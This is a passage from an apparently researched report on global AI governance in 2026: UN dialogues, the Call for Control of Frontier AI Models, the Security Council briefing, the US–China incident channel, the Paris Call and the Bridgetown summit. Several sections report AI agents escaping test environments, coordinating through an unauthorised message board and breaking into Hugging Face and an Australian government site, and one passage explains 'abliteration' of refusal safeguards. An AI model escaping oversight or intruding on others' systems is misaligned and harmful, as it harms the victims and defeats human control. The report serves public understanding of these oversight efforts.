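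Guterres listed four priorities in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*: safety, red lines, help for developing countries, and transparency about the energy and water that data centres use. Under safety, he called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. This would amount to the second of the five degrees of coordination (common tests and standards) and touch on the fourth (verification). He did not say what the baselines should contain or who should write them.

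Guterres was much more specific about children. He proposed a pledge under which companies would test any system that children can reach, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help. His red lines also differed from those of the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024, who wanted to forbid AI systems from copying themselves or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. His concerned human rights and keeping people in charge of decisions in courts, hospitals and policing.

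Guterres also acknowledged that the Dialogue's mandate was limited to civilian AI. "But AI does not respect that line", he said, because the same models and chips had reached the battlefield. He repeated his call to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which states were discussing elsewhere.

#### Where the United States, China and the EU stood

Before the meeting opened, the United States had rejected global governance of AI, China had backed the UN as the main channel for it, and EU governments had supported the panel.

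The Dialogue put little pressure on China, the EU or the United States to change position. It could not bind China or the EU, so they gave up almost nothing by supporting it, and the United States could disregard it with as little consequence. Brookings titled its briefing for a separate meeting later in July *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

#### Who was new to the talks

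Guterres said that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. A figure attributed to him is that 111 countries had not previously taken part in international talks on governing AI. This is not a count of countries that agreed to anything in Geneva. The figure is not in his opening speech, where he also did not specify which earlier talks he meant.

The figure of 111 is easy to confuse with the 118 in the panel's report. The second number comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, which in 2025 described 118 countries, mostly in the global South, as not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. It matches the advisory body's count from 2024. Neither number measures influence. A delegation that attends for two days among nearly 4,000 people has joined the talks but may have had little effect on them.

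#### A summary, and a negotiation in 2027

The Assembly had decided a year in advance, in clause 7, that the outcome would be a summary written by the co-chairs, who do not need the agreement of the governments present. Participants in the discussion of safe and secure AI could therefore propose common baselines, and the co-chairs could report wide support for them, but the Dialogue could not adopt them as rules. This procedure prevents a single government from blocking the summary, but it also lets any government say that the summary reflects the views of others.

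Governments are supposed to agree on the wording of "common understandings" at the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN*. These will then feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, before the second Dialogue.

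## The call for control, the Security Council and the Trump–Xi meeting, September 2026

Governments returned to frontier AI long before the second Dialogue was due, because AI agents under test had begun to reach other people's computers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took about 17,600 actions over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic first disclosed that its models had reached three outside organisations, and later reported a fourth case. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted beyond the limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI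 and Elon Musk of xAI agreed.

### The argument about pace

OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the idea in June. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", Gizmodo reported. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be a good thing, if it were possible. In July, employees of leading laboratories published a letter asking for international coordination in building the tools for pacing AI development.

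Both companies had in mind a slowdown that their competitors would join, which would require diplomacy. Many Americans object that a pause would give China an advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that, in response, some experts propose a deal modelled on nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and checks that the other is keeping to them.

Donald Trump sided with the objectors on 14 September, dismissing the warnings as a "global warming scam" and claiming that China would benefit from attempts to restrict AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). On the same day, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to governments and AI developers asking them to draw up a road map for governing advanced models, through multilateral forums and in line with human rights law, according to Tiền Phong's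 *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*.

#### China's answer, 15 September

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded the next day, just after the release of version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. He said Beijing had noted the American industry's remarks. He agreed that governments should strengthen safeguards promptly but did not endorse a slower pace. He said China gives equal weight to development and security and wants a global framework built on "broad-based consensus".

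Amodei and other Western executives had also urged Washington to restrict sales of powerful AI chips to China. Guo replied that talk of threats and hostile competition made it harder for countries to cooperate on governing AI, Tiền Phong reported. Chinese officials could easily see a general slowdown combined with tighter chip controls as a plan to preserve the American lead.

In an article of 13 September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats to cybersecurity. He wanted tighter government control of AI, partly to protect political stability. His ministry would have an interest in hearing early about dangerous American models, and an equally strong interest in keeping foreigners away from Chinese ones.

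#### Von der Leyen's speech, 16 September

In her annual address to the European Parliament, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential, and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also proposed talks with the main laboratories about the pace of development.

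The Commission cannot use the AI Act to order a laboratory to train its models more slowly, so talks about pace could produce only promises. It was still in a stronger position than in 2023, because three weeks earlier its AI Office had sent formal questions to the companies the Commission wanted to talk to.

Joint testing was an obvious starting point for the cooperation with Canada and Britain. Both countries and the Commission belong to the network of safety institutes, whose members had not yet jointly tested a new model before its release. Her choice of "like-minded" partners resembled Britain's at Bletchley.

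### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. In about a page, the signatories refer to AI systems that got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and then make three demands.

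#### Companies

The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Making tests mandatory would require legislation, because a company cannot bind its competitors and can later abandon its own commitments. The signatories do not say who should legislate. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk already have a legal duty to evaluate them. Most of the other signatory countries would need a new law.

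Testing before deployment would also not have prevented the events that prompted the appeal, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The signatories do not mention the security of test environments, though "safety protocols" could cover it and outside evaluators could check it.

#### Governments

Under the call for control, governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. In 2024, the UN advisory body had suggested that states share reports of incidents too large for their own agencies to handle. The term "serious safety incidents" is broader and could include a failure that a laboratory contained by itself, but it still needs a definition. The provision on access to expertise and evaluation is meant for countries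 that will use frontier models but cannot test them, and it probably made the text easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

#### A new institution

UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The third function is new in an appeal by heads of government, and making it work would take several steps. If the threshold were a model's ability to attack a power grid without human help, experts would first have to agree on a test for it. The developer or a safety institute would then run the test, and the institution would have to learn the result, perhaps from a company reluctant to report it. It could call governments together only after that. The network's first exercise had shown that small differences in method change a model's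 score, so governments might spend the first meeting arguing over whether the model had crossed the threshold. The text also leaves open what they could decide, and no pause or ban would follow automatically.

"Enable verification" is also ambiguous. The institution could send its own inspectors, or it could approve methods that states then use to check one another. Støre compared the body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), which suggests inspectors. But the IAEA verifies promises that states made in a treaty, and the appeal contains no such promise. The appeal reaches the fourth of the five degrees of coordination but not the fifth, binding limits. The leaders did not ask for a slowdown either, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes.

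Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement is not binding, names no technical thresholds and creates no agency. The same is true of nearly every text since Bletchley. But demand for an institution had grown since 2024, when the UN advisory body decided against recommending an agency, partly because governments showed little interest in one. In 2026 the leaders of 20 countries asked for one to be explored. Unlike the General Assembly's resolutions, their statement does not exclude military AI.

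### Who signed and who did not

Twenty-two people signed at the launch. Von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, and the other 21 came from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| European Union | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain; von der Leyen for the Commission |
| Rest of Europe and Türkiye | Iceland, Moldova, Norway, Türkiye |
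| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Americas | Canada |

Only eight of the EU's 27 member governments were on this first list, and von der Leyen's signature does not commit the other 19. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which also signed, had founded WAICO with China two months earlier. They evidently saw no conflict between the Chinese organisation and a European proposal for a different one.

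Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. The same reasoning would fit most of the smaller countries. Guterres, who had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats the week before, welcomed the appeal the day it appeared, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

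The first list of signatories included none of the five countries with a veto in the Security Council: the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia.

The published text does not explain these absences, and the evidence for each is different:

- The United States came closest to stating a reason. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. An institution that sets standards and enables verification would presumably count as one.
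- China wants global rules under the UN, and the appeal addresses UN member states. Beijing may have disliked the prospect of verification, or joining a text that European governments had drafted, but it did not say so.
- France was about to chair the Security Council's meeting on the same subject, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN. Its absence is hard to read as opposition.
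- Britain told the same meeting that it would put AI at the centre of its presidency of the G20 in 2027. It may have preferred a process of its own, but it gave no reason for staying off the list.

The statement remained open for other leaders to endorse.

The UN's Scientific Panel published its first thematic brief on the same day, on the risk that AI agents act against their developers' intentions. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how OpenAI's agents left their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face. The panel had not listed this subject among its plans in July. It produced the assessment in about two months, whereas its next annual report would not have appeared until 2027.

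### The Security Council, 23 September

France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting. The Council had discussed AI before, first in July 2023, but had never treated the safety risks of increasingly capable systems as a separate subject. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in computing, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* reports another reason from an unnamed European diplomat, that algorithms reacting to one another might one day start a war.

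Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a better example that day. He told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and opened files that were not public. The Indian Express reported the disclosure in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An American company's software had intruded on another state, apparently without anyone intending it, and the public learned of it three months later. Albanese had signed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal two days before the disclosure.

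#### What the scientists and companies proposed

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, spoke first. He said the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human." He acknowledged the suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, saying that the race was a result of their own choices and that they could slow down.

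Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, followed. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the four asked for, and Stanciuc reports Bengio's call for licensing.

| Speaker | Tests and standards | Incidents | Limits and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | A common definition and a shared reporting system | Licences for frontier AI |
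| Altman | Common ways to measure abilities and assess risks | Fast reporting and classification, with secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | Companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe |
| Amodei | Worldwide tests for misuse and loss of control | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that let states verify commitments |
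| Delangue | Stronger standards for monitoring AI | Compulsory sharing of full records of what an agent did | None reported |

All four wanted better incident reporting. This demand is the most clearly linked to the summer's events, and it would burden companies less than a limit on training. Delangue's version would be the most useful to investigators, because a full record shows each step an agent took, including steps a company might leave out of a summary. Such a record could also help attackers, so governments would have to decide who may read it.

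Amodei described the ban on biological weapons as a narrow agreement that every country could support. They could support it because most already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids them to develop such weapons by any method, including with AI. A new agreement would add something only if it included verification, which the convention lacks, or imposed duties on the companies whose models could help private groups make these weapons.

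Licensing goes further than anything the companies proposed, since an authority can refuse a licence. Recommending it to the Council as co-chair of the Scientific Panel also put Bengio in an awkward position, because in July he had explained that the panel made no recommendations because they would politicise its work. Governments that distrust the panel will now find it harder to separate its evidence from his view, though his view does not weaken that evidence.

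Delangue was the least comfortable with the language of catastrophe and warned against science-fiction imagery. He thought the greatest danger was an imbalance of power, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed more open-source AI as the remedy. He said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model was less restricted than comparable American tools. This example supports his point about defenders, who need capable models at short notice, but attackers would also benefit from fewer restrictions.

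#### Kratsios and Fu Cong

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said fast progress was no reason to pause development or create new global structures. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, and he wanted such bodies to share best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. This is a reasonable argument for scientific assessment before regulation, but it is hard to reconcile with the American vote in February against appointing the Scientific Panel, whose purpose is to help governments understand the technology.

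He said Washington was, among other things, testing new models with the laboratories and coordinating the repair of software vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The administration had also intervened more forcefully than the speech suggested. Over the summer it had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, Fortune reported, and it ran a nominally voluntary review of models before release. Its objection was to foreigners having a say in such decisions.

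Kratsios called AI "superintelligence" throughout. Trump had proposed the word a day earlier, saying that "artificial" made AI sound fake. Researchers usually reserve the term for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but in the American documents that followed, it means AI in general.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted states to "form a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said large technology companies should submit to regulation by law. Much of his speech was about the United States. He attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, referring to Pax Silica, an American-led effort to make Western AI and chip supply chains less dependent on China. He also argued that dividing countries into camps would leave them with incompatible technical standards and threaten security,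 according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

Fu's position was much closer than Kratsios's to what the 22 signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian appeal had asked for. But he used the word "consensus", and if a framework needs everyone's agreement, the United States can block it, and so can China if the text goes further on inspections than Beijing likes. China could therefore support a framework in September without deciding what it would accept in one. Russia's representative was more explicit about the limits. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control of AI, and that international dialogue should proceed by consensus between governments.

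Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The meeting was a briefing, which does not require the Council to make a decision. The United States could have vetoed any resolution that imposed obligations.

### Singapore's framework convention

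Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier. On 27 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, offered the most concrete idea about legal form. He suggested that the UN treat AI somewhat as it had treated climate change and explore "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", according to The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI*.

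A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and establishes a regular conference of its members, who negotiate detailed obligations later. The climate convention of 1992 worked this way. Countries with very different interests could join because joining committed them to little, and they added binding targets for richer countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. For AI, the first treaty might contain only a duty to report serious incidents and a procedure for agreeing on tests, and a later protocol could set thresholds.

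The drawback is that this approach is slow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, thirteen years after the climate convention, and the United States never ratified it. An AI convention on that schedule would produce its first hard limits in the late 2030s. It could still be worth having for rules that need nearly every country to take part, provided smaller agreements covered the models of the next few years.

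Balakrishnan also thought AI might need an institution to set common technical standards, as other fields have. This sounds more like ICAO than the IAEA-style body Støre had in mind. The difference matters to a country such as Singapore, which wants to use foreign models safely and would gain more from a certificate it can trust than from a right to inspect laboratories.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

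On 20 September, in preparation for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, American and Chinese officials promised further talks on AI safety and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The German Marshall Fund expected little from the summit, given the record of earlier talks, but thought the two governments could at least build communication channels they would need later.

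After Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other of high-risk AI incidents. They also agreed to a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The two governments described the result differently. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and in its own statement called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference in names matters only if it becomes a disagreement over scope, for example if one side wants to discuss only hypothetical future systems and the other wants to include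 models already on sale.

The leaders' own remarks differed more in substance. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and asked for more communication. Trump told reporters that they had not spent much time on the subject. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he said. If he sees cooperation as giving away a lead, he is unlikely to offer China test results, but he could still want a warning when a Chinese agent escapes, as happened with Kimi-K3.

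The channel is the first arrangement that commits the two main AI powers to telling each other about dangerous AI events. They had exchanged complaints in Geneva in 2024, and in Lima they had agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons. The channel's value depends on which events count as high-risk. The attack on Hugging Face involved American companies on both sides, so Washington could reasonably treat it as a domestic matter, although the next such swarm might hit a hospital in Shanghai. If a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American network, Beijing would have to report something that looks like espionage and expect Washington to believe that it wasn't.

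A line of communication also works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The same could happen with AI, and the risk is highest in a crisis, when the two governments trust each other least. Using the line regularly for minor incidents would help, because officials would learn who their counterparts are and what a normal report looks like.

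Other countries are not part of the channel. If an American AI agent enters another Australian database, the Australian government will still depend on OpenAI or the US government to tell it. The shared reporting that the Finnish–Norwegian appeal called for would have covered this case.

### The White House accord, 29 September

Five days after the summit, Trump signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

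The external auditor is the most useful part for frontier safety. The UN's Scientific Panel had found in July that developers largely assess their own models, and the signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian appeal had asked for independent evaluation. But an audit of internal controls is narrower than an evaluation of the model. It usually establishes whether a company follows its own procedures, and a company can follow them and still release a model that helps people build weapons. To find out whether a model does so, the auditor would have to test it or examine someone else's tests.

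The accord also shows that the Trump administration would accept outside checks on AI companies if the arrangement was American and voluntary. The president endorsed it two weeks after calling those companies' warnings a scam. European officials could use the auditors' findings if the companies chose to share them. The Commission already has a legal right to ask for much of the same information.

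## Two calls for action and a one-year deadline, October to December 2026

### A Chinese approach to the Commission

On 23 October 2026 the newsletter Rapporteur reported that China had offered the European Commission a place in WAICO, the organisation that 29 countries had founded in Shanghai in July. Diplomats told the newsletter that the Commission had informed national experts of the offer earlier that week. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the same day that the Commission had received no official invitation, Interfax reported.

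Both accounts can be true. Chinese diplomats may have raised the idea informally, and the Commission had reason to tell the member governments about even an informal offer, because it cannot take the EU into an international organisation without their consent. Full membership would also have been awkward because WAICO is open to states, and the EU is not one. WAICO's Council can, however, admit international organisations as observers.

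No EU or G7 country had joined WAICO, so a European seat would have helped China answer the charge that the organization mainly serves China's influence. The Commission, which had sent questions to Chinese developers two months earlier, would have gained regular contact with Chinese officials. But it would have gained no way to make those developers answer, because WAICO's members apparently accept no safety duties.

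Regnier said the EU already worked on AI risks with like-minded partners in the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Two of those bodies, the UN and the G20, include China. He added that the EU had recently joined Pax Silica.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first countries to sign its declaration. Members cooperate to make the AI supply chain less dependent on China, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The EU is a useful partner because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

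Pax Silica's members control much of the chip supply, though the group does not deal with whether a finished model is safe. China's ambassador had attacked the group in the Security Council a month earlier, and Beijing would presumably distrust any verification scheme in which the group's members tracked chips. By joining, the EU also made it harder for the Commission to act as a go-between for Washington and Beijing.

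### The Paris Call, 9 November

Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty people, some at the Élysée Palace and many by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color also lists the UN, the OECD and seven companies as represented, but not China. The Arabic news site Arab48 noted that the EU had no official representatives there.

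The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first signatories as six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

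Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, said that 17 states and ten developers had endorsed the text by 20 November. He did not mention the Commission among them, but he named it as a supporter of the Finnish–Norwegian Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 32 states had backed by then.

The Dutch government published the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on Government.nl. The declaration is longer and more practical than the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, and companies signed it alongside governments.

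| Subject | What the signatories accept | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | Who writes it, by when, and which results are unacceptable |
| Public repository | Publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Who decides what is sensitive |
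| Incident alerts | The value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information quickly | Deadlines, and whether a new mechanism is needed |
| Shutdown | Developers build ways to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use | When a developer must use them |
| Liability | Laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Who pays, and which country's courts decide |

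#### Evaluation and the public repository

A standard reporting format would make it easier to account for the differences in method that had caused problems in the network of safety institutes. If every institute reported how it had prompted a model, which tools the model could use and how many attempts it had, a ministry without its own testers could compare two models properly.

The repository would contain the least information about the most serious dangers. A detailed result on biological weapons might show an attacker what a model can do, so testers would probably withhold it. Publishing test questions would also let later models learn the answers. Governments would need to keep some tests secret and find another way for countries outside the group to trust the results.

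#### Incident alerts

The signatories want to share information about serious cyber incidents, loss of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". This wording could cover a near miss that a laboratory contained on its own. The UN advisory body's 2024 proposal would have left out such a case.

But they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must make their first report to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, while the Paris Call sets no deadline and gives no government the right to a report.

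#### Shutdown mechanisms

The political commitment to build shutdown mechanisms, which OpenAI and Anthropic have now accepted, is the part most relevant to the summer's incidents because it covers training and internal use. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at that stage.

However, the commitment does not cover downloaded copies of a model. The signatories acknowledge a related danger, the removal of safeguards through "abliteration". This means finding the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request and suppressing it so that the model complies. Anyone with a model's weights can attempt this. Developers acknowledge that it is important to address the risk, but do not promise to withhold weights.

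#### Liability

Governments accept that their laws should clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage. Such laws could eventually matter more than the technical promises, because a company that expects to pay for the damage from an escape has a financial reason to prevent one. At present, a victim abroad might have to sue in the developer's home country and prove fault using records that the developer holds.

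The signatories did not agree on a rule for such cases. Governments could make the developer pay whenever its agent causes damage, or only when the victim proves negligence. The EU had shelved its plan for AI liability rules, so its members at the meeting had no common position.

#### Why CeSIA found it weak

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that had helped organise an international appeal for red lines in 2025, said the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc herself pointed out that the signatories set no shared risk limits. They agree to evaluate models for dangerous abilities, but no one has to withhold a model even if it does badly on every test.

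The Paris Call is weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies at least promised to hold back models that exceeded their own limits. The Élysée's communiqué on the meeting also gives no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

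The list of urgent priorities includes "verification" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch copy, but not in the Canadian one. This makes little practical difference, because none of the commitments that follow lets one government check another.

In a later video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can enter a market. France could not impose this condition alone, because EU rules govern the sale of AI models in France and the Commission would have to propose changing them. The proposal would also need support from governments that had not been at the meeting.

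### The Bridgetown summit, 23 November

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the UN's Scientific Panel met alongside the summit.

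Guterres told the General Assembly in September that he wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (ITWeb, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*), and he later added a deadline in Bridgetown.

Reports differ on what Guterres asked states to do. He called on them to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to a UN News report carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, which quotes him through the news agency AFP, says he asked them to draw up the framework over the next year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) also report the deadline, so he almost certainly set one.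 The difference still matters because, under the first version, a reluctant government could claim to have answered the call by attending a single meeting.

#### What the framework would contain

The UN News report lists six elements:

- safety measures that countries hold in common
- compatible methods of testing
- standards and clear safeguards
- a minimum of transparency
- independent evaluators and overseers for advanced models
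- help for countries that could not otherwise apply the framework

In his opening remarks, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terms, lessons from serious incidents and a greater ability to test AI locally, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Xinhua reported that he also wanted more openness about near misses. He did not want one model for every country.

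Three days before the summit, Gill had said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries could use to build their own AI safety infrastructure (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

The term "risk management framework" has a US precedent in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in 2023. Organisations use it to assign responsibility for an AI system, identify and measure its risks, and decide how to respond. A UN version could serve governments in a similar way.

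For example, the health ministry of Barbados could use the framework to decide which tests to ask for when buying a medical chatbot from a supplier. If a foreign safety institute had already published results for the underlying model in a form officials could read, they would only have to test how the chatbot handles local speech. They could report any dangerous advice it gave in the same terms as every other country. None of these steps needs a treaty, but each depends on a supplier or a foreign institute being willing to share information.

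#### Independent oversight without a treaty

Gill's description fits most of the six elements, but not independent oversight of advanced models. Overseeing a model requires the power to examine it even when the developer objects. EU law gives the Commission that power. Under a voluntary UN framework, outside evaluators would depend on companies to invite them.

Guterres could mean a milder form of oversight, in which an international body reviews how well countries apply the framework. ICAO does this for national aviation authorities. But ICAO's members have accepted its standards in a convention, and most governments do not yet have an AI authority to review. The Scientific Panel has no mandate for such reviews.

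#### Capacity and the proposed fund

Many governments could not apply such a framework yet. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to digital incidents and low-income countries have six. The day before the summit, the Scientific Panel published a brief on the value of testing AI in local languages. UN News reported that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test in English would therefore give the government of Barbados or Senegal only part of the information it needs.

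Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to reduce these differences. L'Orient Today reported that he had earlier said he would ask the General Assembly to establish it. The target is about $3 billion in initial pledges, according to Berliner Zeitung, but the hosts named no donors. The UN advisory body estimated in 2024 that a similar fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, so $3 billion would last at least three years.

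A UN-supported network for training and cooperation already has 27 centres in five regions. Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that countries in a region share pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models. Shared chips would help these countries build and test small models, but would not let them inspect a frontier model whose developer keeps the weights private.

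#### Mottley's kill switch

Mottley agreed with an interviewer that a laboratory should have to pay if one of its AI agents broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to disconnect the laboratory's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of buying the technology.

Her idea differs from the shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call because it would put the buyer in charge. That would help if a model in a Barbadian ministry malfunctioned, but not against an agent that a laboratory was running in California, because the Barbadian government would have no connection to cut. Payment for damage would cover that case if a court could make the laboratory pay.

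Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power over a large developer. If several Caribbean governments put the same condition in their contracts, a company would find it harder to refuse. They would also need a way to keep essential services running without the model, or officials would hesitate to switch it off.

#### American and Chinese attendance

Before the summit, UN News reported that a senior diplomat would represent the United States and that the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Neither description suggests a delegation that could make commitments for its government. An expert from a Chinese university could explain how Chinese laboratories test their models, but could not promise to share the results.

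The published accounts of the day name no American or Chinese official, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either government. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, unlike its English one, does not mention the one-year deadline and concentrates on unequal capacity. The difference fits China's priorities but is weak evidence of Beijing's position, because it may only reflect how two journalists summarised a press conference.

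The organisers had excluded military uses of AI from the discussion. Guterres nevertheless repeated his call to ban autonomous weapons, and said only two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to weaponise AI.

#### The Call to Action

The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. The two hosts instead issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. It is a political appeal without firm funding, Berliner Zeitung reported, and nobody knows which states will formally support it.

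Mottley said participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister for transport and communications, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. That appeal was for states to explore an institution that would enable verification, but the published elements of Guterres's framework include oversight and no such institution.

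### What followed

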